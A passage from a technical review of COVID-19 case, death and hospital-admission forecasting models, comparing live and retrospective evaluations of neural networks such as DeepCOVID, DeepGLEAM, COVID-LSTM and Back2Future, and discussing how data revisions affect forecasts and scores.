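The forecasts were least reliable when cases were changing fast. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% intervals for the following week contained the true count in fewer than half of the states and territories. Coverage fell below 50% again as the Delta and Omicron waves grew. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021, and in the last set, the reported counts fell outside the ensemble's 95% interval for most locations at every horizon.

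Lopez and colleagues also classified each week in each state as increasing, peak, decreasing or nadir. Teams generally forecast too few cases while cases were rising and too many while they were falling, and they predicted increases most often for weeks that turned out to be peaks. The baseline always forecasts a flat line, but it beat most teams in the increasing and decreasing phases because its ranges were wide enough to allow for a change in either direction. Training a network to minimise squared error does not teach it to represent such uncertainty.

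Cramer and colleagues found the same bias in death forecasts, with models underpredicting rising deaths and overpredicting falling ones. In some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals covered fewer than 80% of the outcomes. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that many but not all of 15 models beat a simple baseline in early 2021. The rebound in cases caused by the Alpha variant that March was hard to predict, even though restrictions were fairly stable.

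These results are prospective, but researchers identified the waves in hindsight. Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring only the turning points can reward a model that regularly predicts dramatic changes, even when none occur.

The best live forecaster of US cases was LNQ-ens1, a combination of three machine-learning models whose developers set the weights by hand each week. It had a lower WIS than the hub's ensemble, and its 95% intervals had at least 90% coverage for counties, states and the nation. However, it took part for only about two thirds of the period and stopped in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Pairwise scoring adjusts for the missed weeks by comparing models on the same forecasts, but it cannot show how LNQ-ens1 would have handled Delta. Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether its success came from a component model, the data or the manual weighting.

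### DeepCOVID and the recurrent entries

DeepCOVID, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, joined the US hub in April 2020 as its first purely data-driven deep-learning model. Rodríguez, Tabassum and colleagues write in *DeepCOVID* that they had only a month of non-zero data at the time, so it was "unclear how to effectively train a recurrent neural network". They instead chose a feed-forward network with hidden layers of 10, 5 and 2 units. Its inputs are the latest value of the target and up to 24 other signals, including test results, mobility, hospital data and symptom surveys.

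With all 25 inputs, the network has about 330 parameters, compared with about 15,000 for a 50-unit LSTM with the same inputs. Even 330 is a lot for one month of data, so the team used two further safeguards. They trained 80 networks for each forecast, each on a different random resample of the data, and used the spread of the results as the uncertainty range. They also trained each network from 20 random starting points and kept the run with the lowest training error, which guards against a failed run but not against overfitting, since it selects the closest fit. For forecasts further ahead, they added the shorter-range forecasts to the training data so that successive weeks would be consistent.

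Rodríguez and colleagues report results for forecasts that DeepCOVID made in real time from June 8 to September 7, 2020. It had a lower percentage error than the hub ensemble on national deaths one and two weeks ahead, but its results for individual states were mixed. Their examples include a national peak and an upturn in California that the network forecast three weeks early. The team chose these examples afterwards, and three months of forecasts for one country provide few independent tests.

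In Cramer and colleagues' longer and more informative evaluation, DeepCOVID's relative WIS of 0.75 tied for fifth among the individual entries, well behind the ensemble's 0.61. It was one of only four models, including the ensemble, that beat the baseline both one and four weeks ahead in at least three of the four phases of the pandemic. Ten individual entries had a lower absolute error in their point forecasts, so part of DeepCOVID's success came from reasonable uncertainty ranges.

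The people running DeepCOVID also contributed to its record. Each week they could check which signals were driving a forecast and drop any that looked unreliable, and they estimated missing hospital data for 11 states. The record is good evidence that a small, carefully run network can be useful early in a pandemic. It is not evidence for recurrent networks, which the developers avoided because data were scarce.

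Wu, Gao and colleagues (2021) built *DeepGLEAM* on GLEAM, a simulation that moves infections between more than 3,200 areas of the world along commuting and flight routes. They trained a recurrent network with eight units to predict GLEAM's errors on deaths in the 50 states, with air travel linking the states. The data covered only 16 weeks. Their retrospective test, which began in mid-August 2020, also included a network that forecast deaths without GLEAM. The table gives the RMSE.

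| Horizon | Network alone | GLEAM | DeepGLEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 239.94 | 73.59 | 66.03 |
| 2 weeks | 213.31 | 65.46 | 57.67 |
| 3 weeks | 189.49 | 73.75 | 70.12 |
| 4 weeks | 161.88 | 70.16 | 70.75 |

The network alone did poorly on scarce data, with two to three times GLEAM's error. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to shifts in the epidemic's dynamics. The correction lowered GLEAM's error by an average of 6.6%, but the test covered only about four weeks.

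DeepGLEAM's retrospective improvement over GLEAM did not hold up in live forecasting. In Cramer and colleagues' evaluation, the two models had the same relative absolute error, 0.78, and DeepGLEAM had a worse WIS. Its 50% intervals were too wide, containing 70% of the outcomes, while GLEAM's were too narrow, containing 37%. The comparison is imperfect because DeepGLEAM submitted about three quarters as many forecasts, over a different set of weeks. Still, this is a rare case in which a recurrent network's retrospective gain can be compared with its live record.

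Other recurrent networks forecast county cases. *A seq2seq model to forecast the COVID-19 cases* uses an encoder–decoder network, whose forecasts entered the hub's ensemble on January 4, 2021. FAIR-NRAR, a recurrent network from Facebook's AI researchers, also used deaths, mobility and local policies as inputs. An LSTM outscored it, and the results of both appear below.

A network can help an ensemble without ranking high if its errors differ from the other models' errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2026) reports an average correlation of about 0.60 between the errors of US case models. The death ensemble had a relative absolute error of 0.66, only 1% better than the best single model's 0.67. The paper estimates that 28 models with independent errors, each only 5% better than the baseline, could have reached 0.03. That estimate divides the error by 28, but averaging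 divides the variance by 28, so the error falls only by a factor of $\sqrt{28}$, to about 0.18.

Averaging 28 equally good, unbiased models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 multiplies the typical error by 0.78, according to the formula used earlier for correlated counties. That is about the same reduction as averaging 1.6 independent models. It would lower the median model's error from 0.87 to 0.68, close to the ensemble's actual 0.66. The agreement may be partly luck, because the correlation comes from case models and the errors from death models. It still suggests that correlated errors account for most of the shortfall, and that another network trained on the same short series would add little.

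### COVID-LSTM: a comparison made afterwards

COVID-LSTM forecasts weekly cases in US counties. Lucas, Vahedi and Karimzadeh (2021) describe it in *A spatiotemporal machine learning approach to forecasting COVID-19 incidence* as the first model to beat the hub's ensemble on average at any horizon. The table gives the mean absolute error, in cases per county, over 17 weeks from October 31, 2020.

| Model | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
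|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-LSTM | 87.29 | 110.97 | 121.46 | 133.22 |
| Hub ensemble | 78.77 | 121.87 | 155.40 | 183.32 |
| Hub baseline | 91.13 | 139.55 | 180.14 | 214.62 |
| FAIR-NRAR | 98.31 | 156.96 | 192.08 | 213.10 |

The hub's teams submitted their forecasts in real time, but Lucas and colleagues produced COVID-LSTM's after the period had ended, in what they call "simulations of real-world model deployment". They trained only on weeks before each forecast date, but they describe downloading the Johns Hopkins case series, not archived versions of it. If they did not use archived versions, the LSTM's data included later corrections that the hub's teams did not have.

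Corrections probably don't explain the whole result. They mostly affect the latest weeks, so they should help most at the shortest horizon, where COVID-LSTM lost to the ensemble. Its advantage was largest at four weeks. The test covered one national wave that rose, peaked and fell within 17 weeks, and the researchers chose it for that reason. A model that tends to pull high counts back down would do well over such a period and might do badly during a longer rise. Testing COVID-LSTM on the Delta wave would have helped settle this.

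In other respects this is among the better LSTM studies. It uses many forecast dates, a real last-value baseline and serious competitors, and Lucas and colleagues chose the look-back window on the training data, although another window would have had a lower test error. They also had far more data than a forecaster with one national curve. COVID-LSTM's forecast is the median of ten networks, each with two layers of 64 units and about 54,000 parameters. By the first forecast date, some 3,100 counties with about 20 windows each gave roughly 60,000 training examples, before weeks with zero cases were removed. County curves are strongly correlated, but this is still a much better ratio than 80 examples for 10,000 parameters. The network also received data on people's movements and on Facebook friendships between counties.

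The claim to be first is doubtful, because LNQ-ens1 outscored the ensemble in live forecasts that had ended by June 2021. FAIR-NRAR's live results are a better guide to how a recurrent network performed in practice. Its forecasts were worse than the last-value baseline one to three weeks ahead and less than 1% better four weeks ahead.

### Data revisions

Agencies revise surveillance counts for weeks after they first publish them. *Back2Future* (Kamarthi, Rodríguez and Prakash, 2021) tracked 20 signals and weekly deaths in the 50 US states from June to December 2020, using a new copy of the data each week. For half of the signals, the first published value differed from the final one by an average of 32% or more. Signals took about four weeks on average to settle within 5% of their final value, and deaths took about three. The first published death counts were off by only about 5% on average,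 but in the first week of June a national revision changed death counts by 48%.

A network trained on corrected data learns from complete counts but has to forecast from incomplete ones. Suppose weekly deaths are steady at 400, but the first report of each week's deaths includes 90% of them and the second 97%. The latest three counts then read 400, 388 and 360. In the corrected training data, such a sequence meant an epidemic was declining. A network that continues the latest rate of decline forecasts 267 deaths four weeks ahead, which is 33% too low. The last-value baseline forecasts 360, which is 10% too low. A test on corrected data would not reveal this weakness in the network.

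A network trained on the counts as agencies first published them can learn how incomplete the latest weeks usually are. This requires an archive of earlier versions of the data, which won't exist at first for a new disease.

Back2Future instead corrects the forecasts of an existing model. One recurrent network processes the successive versions of each signal, and a graph connects signals with similar revision histories. Another recurrent network takes in the model's past forecasts together with the first and revised counts. The output is a correction no larger than the original forecast. Kamarthi and colleagues retrained Back2Future every week on the data available at the time and tested it on January to June 2021. It lowered DeepCOVID's absolute error by about 10% both two and four weeks ahead, and the hub ensemble's by 5% at two weeks and 4% at four. Versions without the revision histories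 made most forecasts worse.

This test was retrospective, but it used old versions of the data, which brings it close to live conditions. Those versions also gave recurrent networks an easier learning problem than a single case curve does, because the researchers had more than 30,000 revision sequences from one short pandemic. The improvement levelled off after about six weeks of revision data.

Revisions affect the scores as well as the forecasts. Kamarthi and colleagues found that the absolute error of the models they examined was 9.6 deaths lower on average when they scored forecasts against the first published counts instead of the final ones. A live leaderboard can make models look too accurate until the counts are revised. Late reports can also make the baseline look too weak. When a state adds a large backlog of deaths to one week, the baseline predicts the same inflated count for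 the next four weeks, and Cramer and colleagues found that most other models avoided such errors. For cases, however, Lopez and colleagues got essentially the same results when they repeated their analysis without the weeks that agencies had revised, so revisions don't explain why case forecasts failed when waves were growing.

### Hospital admissions and AI-written programs

Since 2021 the US influenza hub has scored forecasts of hospital admissions. Its ensemble ranked second in the 2021–22 season and fifth of 17 models in 2022–23, according to Dudley and Eisenberg. The leading entry of 2023–24, Flusion from the University of Massachusetts, was not a recurrent network. It combined a small autoregressive model with boosted decision trees trained on many locations and several flu data sources at once. Its real-time performance supports pooling data, although the team had years of flu data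 to train on and no comparable record existed for COVID-19 in 2020.

The evidence of real-time performance is weaker for the pre-trained models, because the comparison of Mantis with 48 other models and the test of Influpaint's four training mixtures were both retrospective.

In 2025, Google researchers reported in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* that they had a large language model write and rewrite forecasting code while a search procedure kept the best-scoring versions. Fourteen of the resulting programs beat the CDC ensemble at forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions. This is an impressive result for an automated search, because people had spent years building the models in that ensemble.

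However, the programs' forecasts were retrospective and the ensemble's were live, so some of the lead may come from corrected data, as with the Google forecasts in the section on test designs. Running the same programs on the admissions counts that the hub's teams had each week would remove that advantage, but the search may still have favoured programs suited to the weeks on which it scored them. To rule that out, Google would have to freeze the programs and submit their forecasts for a full season before the admissions counts arrive.
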